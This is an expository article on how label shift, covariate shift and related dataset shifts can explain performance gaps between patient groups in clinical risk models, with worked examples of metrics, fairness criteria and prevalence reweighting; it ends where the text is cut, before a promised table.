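# Label shift and covariate shift as explanations for performance gaps between patient groups in clinical risk models

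## How a risk model's performance is compared between patient groups

A clinical risk model estimates the probability of an outcome, such as death in hospital or an unplanned return within 30 days of discharge, from recorded data like the patient's age, diagnoses and earlier admissions. Researchers often test one model separately on men and women, older and younger patients, or patients of different races, and the results often differ. A performance gap is the difference in one stated metric between two groups scored by the same model.

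A performance gap between patient groups can mean that the model serves one group badly, but it can also arise because the outcome is more common in one group or because one group is older and sicker. Either difference can shift a metric even when nobody could build a better model from the data. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that data that faithfully represent a population also reflect its health disparities, and that equal performance across groups is an unreliable measure of fairness on such data.

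*An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (Adisa, 2026) reports results by patient group for a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days from 26 inputs per admission. The data come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The test set held the latest 62,285 admissions, 18.06% of which led to a readmission.

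| Group | AUC | Positive predictive value | False negative rate | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.689 | 0.285 | 0.386 | 41,364 |
| Black | 0.694 | 0.286 | 0.387 | 11,299 |
| Hispanic | 0.684 | 0.287 | 0.395 | 3,537 |
| Asian | 0.683 | 0.293 | 0.372 | 1,966 |
| Other or unknown | 0.690 | 0.289 | 0.405 | 4,119 |

AUC measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. The false negative rate is the share of readmitted patients the model did not flag, and positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who were readmitted. Adisa allowed gaps of up to 0.05 in AUC and 0.10 in the false negative rate, found every gap within those limits, and did not correct the model.

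The largest AUC gap in the study was between insurance types, with 0.678 for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, and 0.708 for the small "other" category. Adisa attributes the gap to "payer-complexity confounding rather than algorithmic bias". That may be right, but a table like this one can't test what caused a gap. Adisa also leaves out an important figure, the readmission rate for each group.

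### From a score to a decision

Papers in this field write X for the inputs, Y for the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not), A for the patient's group and R for the score, the risk that the model outputs. The hospital flags a patient if R ≥ τ, where τ is the decision threshold. Adisa used a single threshold of 0.2285 for everyone, the value that maximises the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1).

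Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object to choosing a threshold with the Youden index because it gives a missed case and a false alarm equal importance, which is almost never right in medicine. They would base the threshold on the consequences of each kind of error. Their main example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians often use it with a 10% threshold, which amounts to accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a real cancer. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, state the general rule: if the predicted risks are correct, the best threshold equals the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a missed case. A gap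 in sensitivity between patient groups therefore depends on the threshold as well as the model, and changing the threshold can widen, close or reverse the gap.

Once a threshold is set, every patient falls into one of four categories: true positive (TP, flagged and has the outcome), false positive (FP), true negative (TN) or false negative (FN). N is the total number of patients. Most of the common metrics use these counts, and the rest use the scores directly.

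| Metric | Meaning | Formula | If only prevalence changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags | TP / (TP + FN) | Stays the same |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) | Stays the same |
| AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Chance that a random patient with the outcome scores higher than a random patient without it | P(R₁ > R₀) | Stays the same |
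| Positive predictive value, or precision | Share of flagged patients who have the outcome | TP / (TP + FP) | Changes |
| Accuracy | Share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly | (TP + TN) / N | Changes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Average of PPV over all levels of sensitivity ("recall") as the threshold moves | ∫ PPV d(sensitivity) | Changes |
| Log loss | Average penalty for predicted risks far from what happened, steepest for confident mistakes | −(1/N) Σ [y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)] | Changes |
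| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency | P(Y = 1 given R = r) = r | Changes |

The false negative rate in Adisa's results is 1 minus sensitivity, so it belongs with the metrics that stay the same.

### Why some metrics move with prevalence

Prevalence is the share of a group that has the outcome. The last column of the table shows the case where only prevalence changes, so the spread of scores stays the same among patients with the outcome and among patients without it. This kind of difference between two groups is called label shift. It doesn't affect sensitivity, which is calculated only from patients with the outcome, or specificity, which is calculated only from patients without it. It also doesn't affect AUC, which compares pairs of patients, one with the outcome and one without.

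Accuracy and PPV mix the two kinds of patient. With π for prevalence,

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity

PPV = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)]

A model can have the same sensitivity and specificity in two patient groups but differ in accuracy and positive predictive value (PPV) because the outcome is more common in one group. For example, suppose a model has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90% in two groups of 1,000 patients. In the first group, where prevalence is 20%, the model flags 140 of the 200 patients with the outcome and 80 of the other 800, so its accuracy is 86% and its PPV is 64% (140/220). In the second, where prevalence is 5%, it flags 35 of the 50 patients with the outcome and 95 of the other 950, so its accuracy is 89% and its PPV is 27% (35/130). The model therefore appears to work better in the second group when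 judged by accuracy, but worse when judged by PPV.

The missing readmission rates matter because specificity can't be calculated from PPV and false negative rate alone. For white patients, the PPV of 0.285 and false negative rate of 0.386 fit a readmission rate of 18% with a specificity of about 66%, but they fit a rate of 15% with a specificity of about 73% just as well. Two groups with nearly equal PPVs and false negative rates could therefore have quite different false alarm rates.

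A group's outcome rate, π, can be calculated from the model's accuracy, sensitivity and specificity for that group. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* reports all three for a model that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted. In the version that does not receive race as an input, accuracy was 78.6% for Black patients and 75.0% for white patients, sensitivity was 53.5% and 64.7%, and specificity was 88.6% and 82.9%. Solving the accuracy formula for π gives admission rates of about 28% for Black patients and 44% for white patients. Specificity counts for more when fewer patients are admitted, so the model's high specificity for Black patients raises its accuracy for them. If both groups had the 44% rate, with their own sensitivities and specificities unchanged, accuracy for Black patients would be 73.3%, lower than for white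 patients. If both had the 28% rate, accuracy would still be higher for Black patients, but by 0.9 points instead of 3.6. The difference in admission rates therefore explains most or all of the higher accuracy for Black patients, but not the 11-point gap in sensitivity.

Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. For yes-or-no predictions, accuracy was the most common metric at the general machine learning and fairness conferences, and AUC was the most common at the health conference.

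### The precision-recall area

Researchers often recommend the area under the precision-recall curve for rare outcomes, on the ground that AUC flatters a model when few patients have the outcome. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show what separates the two by writing both in terms of the false positive rate, FPR. Let t be the score of a randomly drawn patient who has the outcome. Then

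AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / P(R > t)]

Prevalence enters the second formula through 1 − π and through P(R > t), the share of all patients who score above t, but it does not appear in the first. A model with no predictive ability has an AUC of 0.5 in any group, whereas its precision-recall area equals the group's prevalence. A precision-recall area of 0.20 is therefore no better than chance in a group with 20% prevalence but respectable in one with 2%.

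Because precision-recall area depends on prevalence, using it to guide model development can favor the higher-prevalence group. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, then repeatedly picked whichever change to the scores most improved the precision-recall area. The model came to perform better in the higher-prevalence group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation, AUC in the other group fell. When they picked changes by AUC instead, both groups improved together. On four real datasets, the predicted pattern appeared where the groups' prevalences were further apart, but results were mixed where they were similar.

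### Log loss and calibration

Log loss is calculated from the predicted risks, without a threshold. Like accuracy, it is a weighted average, in this case of the average penalty among patients with the outcome and the average penalty among patients without it. Prevalence sets the weights, so log loss changes with prevalence unless the two average penalties are equal.

A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. It is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the patients given a predicted risk of 20% have the predicted outcome. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women and found 23% more cancers than the model had predicted, although its AUC was 0.911. Recalibration raised the predicted risks until their average matched the proportion of women with cancer. It didn't change the order of the patients, so the AUC stayed at 0.911. Accuracy at the 10% threshold fell from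 79% to 69% even though the predicted risks had improved, so a drop in accuracy doesn't always mean that a model's risk estimates are worse.

A difference in prevalence alone can make a model that is calibrated in one patient group miscalibrated in another. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated in a group where 20% of patients have the outcome, so half of those who score 50% have it. In a second group, the prevalence is 5%, but the scores of patients with the outcome are distributed as in the first group, and so are the scores of patients without it. The odds of the outcome at every score are then 4/19 of the odds in the first group, so only about 17% of patients who score 50% have the outcome. AUC, sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, but a doctor who relied on the predicted 50% would greatly overestimate the risk in the second group.

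*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the version of Van Calster and colleagues' guidance published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, lists four items as essential: AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, which weighs correct flags against false alarms. Of these four, Adisa's comparison by race includes only AUC.

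### When AUC differs anyway

AUC often differs between groups that differ in prevalence, even though prevalence alone cannot change it. Age groups are the clearest case. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* tests a model that detects heart disease from an electrocardiogram, again on MIMIC-IV. Disease prevalence rose from 31.7% in patients under 65 to 50.9% in those aged 65 to 79 and 69.5% in those 80 and over, while AUC fell from 0.773 to 0.751 to 0.732. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports the same pattern for another model. AUC and event rate correlated at −0.78 across its subgroups, excluding one ethnic group with a very uncertain estimate.

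Higher prevalence did not itself cause the lower AUC, so something that tends to accompany it must differ as well. One plausible candidate is that, among the very old, the sick and the less sick have more similar recorded data, which would make them harder for any model to rank. The second study describes its correlation only as consistent with differences in the mix of patients, not as proof that they are the cause, which seems the right amount to claim.

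Chance can also produce gaps in measured performance, especially when the groups are small. Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, predicted deaths in intensive care and split their test patients into 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The median combination contained five deaths. Sensitivity was 94% for Black women on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, and 40% for Black women in the "other" insurance category. In the latter group, the model flagged two of the five women who died. One more correct flag would have raised sensitivity to 60%.

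### Separation and sufficiency

Two fairness criteria describe what it would mean for a model to perform alike in every group. Both are conditional independence statements, written with the symbol ⊥.

Separation (R ⊥ A | Y) requires that the score R not depend on group A among patients with the same outcome Y. In a model that predicts death, for example, Black patients who will die must have the same distribution of scores as white patients who will die, and Black patients who will live must have the same distribution as white patients who will live. If separation holds, the groups have the same AUC, and the same sensitivity and specificity at every threshold.

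Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | R, requires patients with the same score R to have the same rate of the outcome Y, whatever their group A. For example, patients with a score of 30% must have the outcome equally often in every group. Pfohl and colleagues describe sufficiency as equality of the groups' calibration curves. Groups can meet this criterion and still differ on the other metrics.

The calibration example above satisfies separation but violates sufficiency. In general, a useful model cannot satisfy both when prevalence differs between groups. The false negative rates and PPVs in Adisa's table are only partial tests of separation and sufficiency, respectively. Separation would produce similar false negative rates at one threshold, and similar PPVs are weak evidence of sufficiency.

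A violation of either criterion does not show what caused it. The model was less likely to flag Black emergency patients who needed admission than white patients who needed it, which violates separation. The lower admission rate among Black patients cannot by itself produce this gap. The two groups may have differed in age and illness, which is called covariate shift. The same recorded data may also have corresponded to different risks depending on the patient's race, or the model may have fitted one group less well.

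## Label shift, covariate shift and the other ways two groups can differ

The sensitivity gap between Black and white emergency patients may come from differences in the two groups' data other than the admission rate. Researchers describe such differences with each group's joint distribution, P(X, Y), which gives how often each combination of inputs X and outcome Y occurs. The metrics that can differ between two groups depend on which part of this distribution differs.

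### Two ways to split the same data

Within one group, the rules of probability allow two ways of writing the joint distribution as a product:

P(X, Y) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

The joint distribution of inputs X and outcome Y can be written as P(Y)P(X | Y) or as P(X)P(Y | X). P(Y) is the group's prevalence, and P(X | Y) describes the records of patients with the outcome and of patients without it. P(X) describes the mix of patients, and P(Y | X) is the risk of a patient with given inputs. Both factorizations hold for any data, so choosing between them is a matter of convenience. Pfohl and colleagues define four simple kinds of shift between groups. In each, one factor changes and the other factor in the same factorization stays fixed.

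| Shift | Differs between groups | Same in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Prevalence, P(Y) | Inputs of patients with the same outcome, P(X given Y) |
| Presentation shift | Inputs of patients with the same outcome, P(X given Y) | Prevalence, P(Y) |
| Covariate shift | Mix of patients, P(X) | Risk of patients with the same inputs, P(Y given X) |
| Outcome shift | Risk of patients with the same inputs, P(Y given X) | Mix of patients, P(X) |

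Pfohl and colleagues call it a complex shift when both factors in an equation change. They also point out that covariate shift is the only one of these cases in which a patient's group adds no information about the outcome beyond the inputs. In the other cases, the best possible model would use group membership.

### What each shift looks like in patients

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) describes a model that detects a disease in chest X-rays, in a dataset where the disease is more common among men than among women. This is label shift if diseased chests look the same in both sexes and healthy chests do too. That condition is not literally true. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis*, trained classifiers to tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray and reached an AUC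 of 0.98 or more on two large datasets. They deal with this by dividing an image, in theory, into features the disease produces and features that reveal the group. Label shift is then plausible only for the disease features.

Heart attacks are a good example of presentation shift. *Identification of Gender Differences in Acute Myocardial Infarction Presentation and Management* analysed discharge summaries from a hospital in Pakistan. Among the 3,339 heart attack patients with recorded symptoms, 56% of the women and 69% of the men had chest pain. A model that relies on chest pain would tend to miss more heart attacks in women, even if heart attacks were equally common in both sexes. Age may explain part of the difference, since the women were on average 4.5 years older. *Sex disparities in STEMI pathophysiology*, a review of a severe type of heart attack, cites a meta-analysis that found a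 smaller difference among younger patients, with chest pain in 88.3% of women and 92.4% of men. It also notes that many of the differences in symptoms shrink with age. Both sets of figures cover only people who had a heart attack, but P(X | Y) also includes the symptoms of people who did not, and a model has to assess them too.

Presentation shift can have non-biological causes. In an example from Jones and Glocker, inconsistent referral policies mean that patients in different places have their ultrasound scans at different stages of the same disease.

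Covariate shift can arise with a model that predicts a cardiovascular event within ten years from a patient's age and whether they have diabetes. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, compares a general practice with a diabetes clinic. The clinic's patients are at higher risk, but a 60-year-old with diabetes may have the same risk in either place. The same reasoning applies to two demographic groups if one is older and has more diabetes.

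The risk of diabetes at a given body mass index (BMI) differs between ethnic groups, which is an example of outcome shift. The usual cutoff for obesity, a BMI of 30, comes from studies of exclusively white populations in Europe and the United States, according to *Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk*. Researchers used English health records to find the BMI at which other groups had the same age- and sex-adjusted rate of new type 2 diabetes as white people with a BMI of 30. *Update on Obesity and Its Relationship to Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* reports these BMIs as 23.9 for South Asian, 26.6 for Arab, 26.9 for Chinese and 28.1 for Black people. A model that receives BMI but not ethnicity would therefore underestimate the risk of many South Asian patients.

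The same review notes that South Asian people have a higher percentage of body fat than white people with the same BMI. If a model also used body fat percentage, some of the outcome shift might disappear. Whether two groups show covariate shift or outcome shift can therefore depend on what the hospital measures.

Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, gives the general condition for covariate shift to carry over from the full set of inputs to a summary of them. It is certain to carry over, whatever the second population looks like, only if the summary keeps everything the inputs reveal about the outcome. An imperfect model's score loses some of that information. Patients with the same inputs can therefore have the same risk in both groups while patients with the same score do not.

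### Cause and effect

Researchers usually justify holding one factor fixed with a causal argument. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the process by which a cause produces its effect does not depend on how common the cause is. Pneumonia presumably raises a patient's temperature in the same way whether 5% or 30% of the patients on a ward have it.

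In diagnosis, the outcome Y is usually a disease and the inputs X are its symptoms. P(X | Y) is then stable, and a change in how common the disease is produces label shift. In prognosis, the inputs are usually risk factors, such as age and cholesterol, and the outcome is a later event, such as a heart attack. P(Y | X) is then stable, and a change in the mix of patients produces covariate shift.

Van Amsterdam shows that label shift leaves sensitivity, specificity and AUC unchanged when a model moves from one clinical setting to another. Under covariate shift, a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated, provided that the new setting contains no kind of patient that was absent from the old one, but AUC will usually change. The same mathematics applies when the two settings are two patient groups. Pfohl and colleagues show that any group-blind model satisfies the fairness criterion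 of separation under label shift, while the best possible group-blind model satisfies the criterion of sufficiency under covariate shift.

Unlike the guarantee under label shift, the one under covariate shift holds only if the model estimates risk accurately. If a model underestimates risk only for patients over 80, its average calibration will be worse in a group with a larger share of those patients, even when patients with the same inputs have the same risk in both groups.

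Van Amsterdam also tested the theory on a registry of cardiovascular prediction models, using 1,170 external validations of 342 models. Under the theory, AUC should change more between studies for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, and it did. The variance of the relative change was about eight times as large for prognostic models, with a confidence interval of 3.4 to 15.1. However, only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models. The registry also had no calibration figures, so the part of the theory about calibration went untested.

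Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) write in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that label shift holds in many clinical contexts because recorded data reflect underlying conditions whose prevalence varies. That is reasonable for diagnosis, but most hospital risk models predict later events such as death or readmission, which by the causal argument suggests covariate shift. However, a model's inputs may not cause the event it predicts. A fever on admission, for example, is mostly a sign of the illness that may kill the patient. In van Amsterdam's terms, the fever and the death are then confounded, because both depend on the illness, which the model may not receive as an input. Neither P(X | Y) nor P(Y | X) then has to stay fixed.

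Diagnosis does not fit label shift exactly either. Many diagnostic models include age, which is not a symptom, and tests often work differently on mild and severe disease, which doctors call the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about a third showed a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. Where there was an association, specificity fell by 0.1% to 0.5% for each percentage point of extra prevalence. Under label shift, sensitivity and specificity would not change with prevalence. Causal reasoning can therefore suggest which shift is more likely, but an analyst still has to check the data.

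### Why label shift and covariate shift exclude each other

If prevalence differs between two groups, label shift and covariate shift cannot both hold, except in a case that hardly ever arises in medicine. The proof takes a few lines. By Bayes' rule, with π again for prevalence, the odds of the outcome for a patient with inputs x are

P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = [π / (1 − π)] × [P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0)]

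The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares how often patients with and without the outcome have the inputs x. Label shift means that P(X | Y) is the same in both groups, so the likelihood ratio is the same too. Call the groups A and B and divide B's equation by A's. The likelihood ratios cancel:

odds in B at x / odds in A at x = [π_B / (1 − π_B)] / [π_A / (1 − π_A)]

Because the right-hand side does not contain x, the odds of the outcome differ between the groups by the same factor whatever the patient's inputs. That factor is the ratio of the groups' prevalence odds. If prevalence differs, the factor is not 1, so patients with the same inputs have different risks in the two groups, whereas covariate shift requires their risks to be equal.

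The exception is when the odds are zero or infinite, because multiplying them then changes nothing. Both shifts can hold at once if the inputs determine the outcome for every patient, so that every risk is 0% or 100%. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, give an example with a single numerical input whose values for the two outcomes never overlap. They add a condition to their definition of covariate shift so that it cannot coincide with label shift. Few clinical risk models come close to this case, since a model with such inputs could have an AUC of 1.

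Label shift changes P(Y | X) even though the disease itself stays the same when it becomes rarer. A coughing patient's risk of pneumonia depends on what share of people who cough have it, which depends on how common pneumonia is overall. González and colleagues acknowledge that it seems sensible at first to expect P(Y | X) to stay fixed.

### One fall in prevalence, two versions of group B

Suppose a model has one input, a clinical finding that is either present or absent, and flags everyone who has the finding. In group A, the prevalence of the outcome is 20%, and the finding appears in 80% of patients with the outcome and 20% of those without it. In group B, the prevalence is 10%. The table compares group A with two possible versions of group B, with 1,500 patients in each column.

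| | Group A | Group B, label shift | Group B, covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the outcome | 300 | 150 | 150 |
| … of whom have the finding | 240 | 120 | 70 |
| Patients without the outcome | 1,200 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| … of whom have the finding | 240 | 270 | 70 |
| Share of all patients with the finding | 32% | 26% | 9.3% |
| Risk with the finding (PPV) | 50% | 31% | 50% |
| Risk without the finding | 5.9% | 2.7% | 5.9% |
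| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 47% |
| Specificity | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

In the label shift version, the finding is as common among patients with the outcome, and among those without it, as in group A. The overall odds of the outcome are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 4, so the odds for patients with or without the finding are 4/9 of those in group A. Patients with the finding have even odds in group A, so here their odds are 4 to 9, a risk of 31%. For patients without the finding, the risk falls from 5.9% to 2.7%.

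In the covariate shift version, each patient in group B has the same risk as a matching patient in group A, and fewer patients in group B have the finding. The 1,360 patients without it each have a risk of only 5.9%, but together they account for 80 of the 150 cases. The model misses all 80, so its sensitivity falls to 47%.

In the label shift version, the share of patients with the finding and the risk among those patients both change, so an analyst who starts from P(X) and P(Y | X) would report a complex shift. In the covariate shift version, the prevalence and the sensitivity both change, so an analyst who starts from P(Y) and P(X | Y) would also report a complex shift.

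A difference in prevalence therefore does not prove label shift. Prevalence fell from 20% to 10% in both versions, so a hospital that knew only this could not tell which shift had occurred. The distinction matters because reweighting by prevalence removes the whole PPV gap in the label shift version, while reweighting by the finding removes the whole sensitivity gap in the covariate shift version.

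Data on inputs alone generally cannot separate the two shifts either, as Tasche notes for a second population whose outcomes are not recorded. Suppose a hospital knows only that 26% of group B have the finding. If it assumes label shift, it will calculate a prevalence of 10%. If it assumes covariate shift, it will apply group A's risks, 50% with the finding and 5.9% without, and get 17%. Both prevalences are consistent with the 26%. A share below 20% would rule out label shift, because under label shift a fifth of unaffected patients have the finding.

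A study of performance gaps has outcomes for both groups, so it can directly compare the risk of patients with the same finding. This is quick with one yes-or-no input, but with hundreds of inputs hardly any two patients match exactly, and the comparison needs its own model. Having outcomes also isn't enough to determine why the groups differ. Jones and Glocker stress that opposing causal models can fit the same dataset equally well, so choosing a method for measuring or correcting bias means making a causal assumption.

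### The same names for different things

Papers on this subject use "label shift" and "covariate shift" in ways that contradict each other. A smaller problem is that label shift has other names. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) lists "target shift", "global drift" and "prior probability shift", and González and colleagues add several more.

The confusion is worse when papers use the same name for a wider idea. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (Wan, Caffo and Vedula, 2022) deliberately uses "covariate shift" for any difference in P(X) and "prior probability shift" for any difference in P(Y), whatever else changes. One reason it gives is a comparison of sleep measurements in the general population and in patients at sleep clinics. Prediction performance differed even when people from the general population were matched to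 the clinic patients on measured characteristics, because those characteristics did not include everything that leads a doctor to refer someone to a sleep clinic.

In this wide sense, both versions of group B above show covariate shift and prior probability shift, so the names no longer help to tell them apart. One of Wan and colleagues' examples of prior probability shift is a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, that had lower sensitivity and specificity in primary care than in the specialist setting where researchers had developed it. Under label shift in the strict sense, neither figure could have changed. Wan and colleagues also misstate the older definition of prior probability shift, giving its condition as a fixed P(Y | X), which is the condition for covariate shift. The standard condition is a fixed P(X | Y).

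Causal papers can define these terms differently. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) use a causal diagram that includes the environment, such as the hospital, as a variable. They call any direct effect of the environment on X covariate shift and any direct effect on Y label shift, and add "exclusive" to either term when they mean the narrow kind. In their model for skin conditions, the condition causes the photograph. If photographs of the same condition look different in another country, they call this covariate shift, but in the terms of Pfohl and colleagues it is closer to presentation shift. For a model whose inputs cause the outcome, their "label shift" would include a change in risk among patients with the same inputs, which Pfohl and colleagues call outcome shift.

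Schrouff and colleagues had good reason to want terms for mixtures of shifts, because no single entry in the table of four describes the differences they found. They trained the skin model on cases from the United States and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups rose from 1 percentage point to 13. The Colombian patients were older. Among patients of the same age and sex, three of the 27 categories of skin condition differed in frequency between the two countries, and photographs of the same condition also differed.

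Medical imaging has its own terms for these shifts. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), covariate shift means a change in the characteristics of the images, whether it comes from a new scanner or from different patients. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) separates these two sources, calling a difference in patients' ages, sexes or genetics population shift and a difference in scanners acquisition shift. Its "prevalence shift" corresponds to label shift, and its "manifestation shift", a difference in how the disease shows in the body, corresponds to presentation shift. The distinction between population and acquisition shift matters for performance gaps because a hospital can replace a scanner, but doing so would not remove a difference in age between two groups.

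### Label shift within strata

Label shift can fail to hold between two groups as a whole but still hold among similar patients from each. The spectrum effect article reports that a positive exercise test had a likelihood ratio for coronary artery disease of 3.8 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 141 to 240, and 17.0 in people with a systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140. If blood pressure is higher in one demographic group, the test will perform differently in that group even if it works identically in patients with similar blood pressure from either group.

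Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, turn this idea into a model called conditional probability shift. They separate a few inputs, Z, such as age, from the rest of X. The difference in outcome prevalence between two populations may vary with Z, but patients with the same outcome and the same Z must have the same distribution of the remaining inputs in both populations. The distribution of Z may also differ. Tasche discusses a slightly broader assumption, sparse joint shift, which also covers populations that differ only in the distribution of Z.

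Their example has two populations, each half aged 40 or under and half over 40. In the first, 20% of the younger people and 40% of the older people have a disease. In the second, the figures are 10% and 50%. Overall prevalence is 30% in both, so comparing overall prevalence would show no difference. But two-thirds of the people with the disease are over 40 in the first population, compared with five-sixths in the second. Because age is one of the inputs, P(X | Y) differs, so label shift in the strict sense does not hold.

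Teisseyre and Mielniczuk prove a theorem that extends the odds rule to this case. For a binary outcome, it implies that moving from the first population to the second multiplies the odds at given inputs by the ratio of the second population's prevalence odds to the first's, within the patient's own stratum. This ratio is 4/9 for younger people and 1.5 for older people. Inputs that imply a 50% risk in the first population therefore imply a 31% risk in the second for a younger person and a 60% risk for an older person. A single correction for overall prevalence would leave both at 50%.

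A shift of this kind can produce a performance gap even when overall prevalence is the same. In the example, a finding might appear in 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it, at any age. Among people with the finding, a model built on the first population and given both age and the finding would calculate a risk of 73% for older people and 50% for younger people. If the decision threshold is 60%, the model flags only older people with the finding, so it catches 53% of cases in the first population and 67% in the second.

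The same theorem covers the case where the two populations differ only in their share of older people. If prevalence at each age is the same in both, every multiple is 1, so patients with the same inputs have the same risk, which is covariate shift. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk leave this case out of their definition because it creates no new problem for prediction.

They designed their method for a second population without recorded outcomes. It estimates prevalence at each value of Z by regression, alternating between estimating the missing outcomes and refitting the regression. In tests that included the hospital database MIMIC, it classified patients better than methods built for ordinary label shift, especially when prevalence changed within strata but not overall. In a study of performance gaps, outcomes are recorded, so an analyst can count them in each stratum instead.

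Choosing Z is the hard part. With no variables in Z, the assumption is ordinary label shift. Adding a variable makes the assumption easier to believe, because less has to stay fixed, but it also divides the patients into smaller strata. If Z contained every input, nothing would have to stay fixed, and the assumption could explain any gap.

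## How prevalence reweighting divides a performance gap

Prevalence reweighting estimates how well a model would have performed in one patient group if the outcome had been as common there as in the other. Using outcomes the study has already recorded, the analyst gives more weight to patients with the outcome and less to patients without it, or the reverse, until the weighted prevalence in the first group matches that in the second. The analyst attributes the resulting change in the performance gap to prevalence and calls the remainder the residual gap.

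### The weights

To evaluate a group with prevalence π as if its prevalence were π′, the analyst gives each patient with the outcome the weight π′/π and each patient without it the weight (1 − π′)/(1 − π).

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients. The outcome occurs in 200 patients in group A (20%) and 50 in group B (5%). The model's sensitivity is 70% in group A and 60% in group B, and its specificity is 90% in both. To evaluate group B at 20% prevalence, the analyst gives each of its 50 patients with the outcome a weight of 4 and each of the other 950 a weight of about 0.84. The weighted counts are then 200 and 800, so the total is still 1,000.

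All patients with the same outcome get the same weight, so reweighting doesn't change the distribution of scores among patients with the outcome or among those without it. Label shift therefore always holds between a dataset and its reweighted copy, as Flores and colleagues point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, but it may not hold between group A and group B. If group B's prevalence rose to 20% because its patients grew older, their recorded data would change too, and the reweighted result would be a poor forecast of the model's performance.

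Pfohl and colleagues use weights proportional to the probability that a patient with a given outcome belongs to the group. By Bayes' rule, these equal the prevalence weights up to a constant. But they compare each group with the whole population, which includes the group itself, reweighted to that group's prevalence. In the example, the two groups together have a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 90%, which gives an accuracy of 88.9% at group B's prevalence. Group B's own accuracy is 88.5%, which is 0.4 points lower. Comparing group B directly with group A at the same prevalence gives a gap of 0.5 points. The larger a group's share of the population, the more this method understates its difference from everyone else.

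All of this happens after training and does not change the model, unlike reweighting the training data, which *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) examines.

### Splitting the gap

Write M_B(π) for the metric in group B when evaluated at prevalence π, and M_A(π) for the same metric in group A. The raw gap is then the sum of two differences:

M_B(π_B) − M_A(π_A) = [M_B(π_B) − M_B(π_A)] + [M_B(π_A) − M_A(π_A)]

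The first bracket is the prevalence part of the gap because it compares group B with itself at two prevalences. The second bracket compares the two groups at the same prevalence, which gives the residual gap.

In the example, accuracy is 86.0% in group A and 88.5% in group B, so group B leads by 2.5 points. In group B, the model correctly classifies 30 patients with the outcome and 855 without it. Weighting group B to 20% prevalence changes these counts to 120 and 720, which lowers its accuracy to 84.0%. The prevalence part of the gap is therefore +4.5 points (88.5 − 84.0), and the residual gap is −2.0 points (84.0 − 86.0). Group B's lead comes entirely from its larger share of patients without the outcome, whom the model classifies correctly 90% of the time. At equal prevalence, the model is less accurate in group B because it misses 40% of cases there, compared with 30% in group A.

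The same method works for any metric that averages over patients, such as log loss. Positive predictive value (PPV) is a ratio, so the analyst has to weight the counts in both the numerator and the denominator. In group B, 30 true positives and 95 false positives give a PPV of 24%. Weighting changes these counts to 120 and 80, which raises the PPV to 60%, close to group A's 64%.

### The reference prevalence changes the answer

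The analyst could equally well evaluate both groups at group B's prevalence of 5%. Group A's accuracy is then 89.0%, so the prevalence part is +3.0 points and the residual gap is −0.5 points. The table gives both splits, in percentage points, for three metrics.

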